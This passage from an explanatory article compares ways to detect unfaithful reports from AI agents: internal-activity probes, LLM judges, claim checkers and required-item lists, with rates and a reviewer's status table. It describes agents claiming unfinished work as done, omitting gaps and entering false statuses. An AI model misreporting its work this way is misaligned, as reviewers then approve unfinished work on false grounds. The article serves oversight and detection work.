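The probe can also run while the agent works. When the risk score rises above 0.5, the software interrupts the agent and asks it to check whether its progress rests on real evidence. It does this again before the agent delivers its report. The interruptions had a large effect:

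| Model and prompt | Unfaithful reports without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, neutral prompt | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt asking for honesty | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B, neutral prompt | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, prompt asking for honesty | 37.7% | 14.0% |

Just asking for honesty achieved a good part of the reduction, and any developer can do that. The probe requires access to a model's internals, which most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google don't have. It also needs labelled runs of the particular model, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a frontier model.

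Naagarajan and Streif's results are some reason for caution about failures that leave few traces. Their detector also uses internal activity, but it is trained only on successful runs and flags runs that look unusual by comparison. Its AUROC was 0.79 overall, but only 0.62 on failures in which no tool had returned an error.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it misses |
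|---|---|---|---|
| List comparison | A list of required items, a reliable log and specific admissions | Almost nothing once the list exists | Shallow reading, unlisted requirements, false claims about results |
| LLM judge of success | The transcript, and preferably access to the files or database | A model call for each run | Failures that leave no trace in what it sees |
| Advani's simple detector | Labelled examples from the same kind of work | About a millisecond per run | Many failures in unfamiliar subjects |
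| FaithDetector | The full report and transcript | A strong model has to read both | Omissions, and mistakes that the transcript doesn't reveal |
| LEDGER | The full transcript and a human reviewer | A model to build the graph, and the reviewer's time | Whatever the reviewer overlooks, since it gives no verdict |
| MCAIR | The model's internals and labelled runs | Training a probe for each model, and extra steps for the agent | Which claim is false, since it gives only a risk score |

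For most developers, the list comparison is the best place to start because it takes the least effort and finds omissions, which claim checkers are likely to miss.

The rarer false claims are, the less likely an alarm is to be correct. In the sample from Yang and colleagues, about one claim in five was unfaithful, and 91% of FaithDetector's alarms were correct. If only one claim in 50 were unfaithful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, 44% of its alarms would be correct. A team whose agents rarely make false claims should use such a detector to decide what to check first, rather than to reject work automatically.

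### What a reviewer can do today

A reviewer doesn't need any of these tools to demand a better report. She can give the agent the list of required items at the start and ask for a status and evidence for each one. Anything without a status counts as not done, as in Anthropic's feature list. For the 40-file review, with one test added, the result might be:

| Item | Agent's status | Evidence | How the reviewer treats it |
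|---|---|---|---|
| Files 1–31 | Read | Log entries for each file | Done |
| Files 32–35 | Not read | None needed | Not done |
| Files 36–40 | Blank | None | Not done |
| Refund tests | Passed | Output from before the latest code change | Not done for this version |

The five gaps the agent would have left out of an ordinary report now appear as blanks. The reviewer doesn't approve the release based on a blank row, but before sending anyone to repeat the work, she can check the log in case the agent read the file and forgot to fill in the row.

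The last row follows the rule in *Loop Engineering* (2026) that a task can close only when every required claim has passing evidence for the current version. Khan and K S estimate that 57.8% of the to-do items that agents marked complete after editing code had no check in between. The evidence must also fit the claim. A successful build, for instance, doesn't show that the program works for a user.

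Software can enforce the same rule. In *StructAgent* (2026), a separate auditor checks an agent's claim that its work is done. In one task, the agent had to fill in the host city for 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. The auditor rejected its first claim, when only eight cities were present, and accepted the work when all 21 were there. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), likewise, a check that the working agent can't alter decides whether the work is done. Someone still has to measure how often that check accepts unfinished work.

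An agent can enter a false status. If it marks files 36–40 as read without reading them, software can catch this by comparing the table with the log. If a person has to examine the evidence, she can check a sample. With five false entries among the 36 files marked as read, she has a 55% chance of finding at least one if she checks five at random, and an 83% chance if she checks ten. If some items matter more than others, Yang and colleagues advise concentrating on the claims people rely on when deciding what to accept, merge or deploy. In the payments program, she would start with the refund tests.
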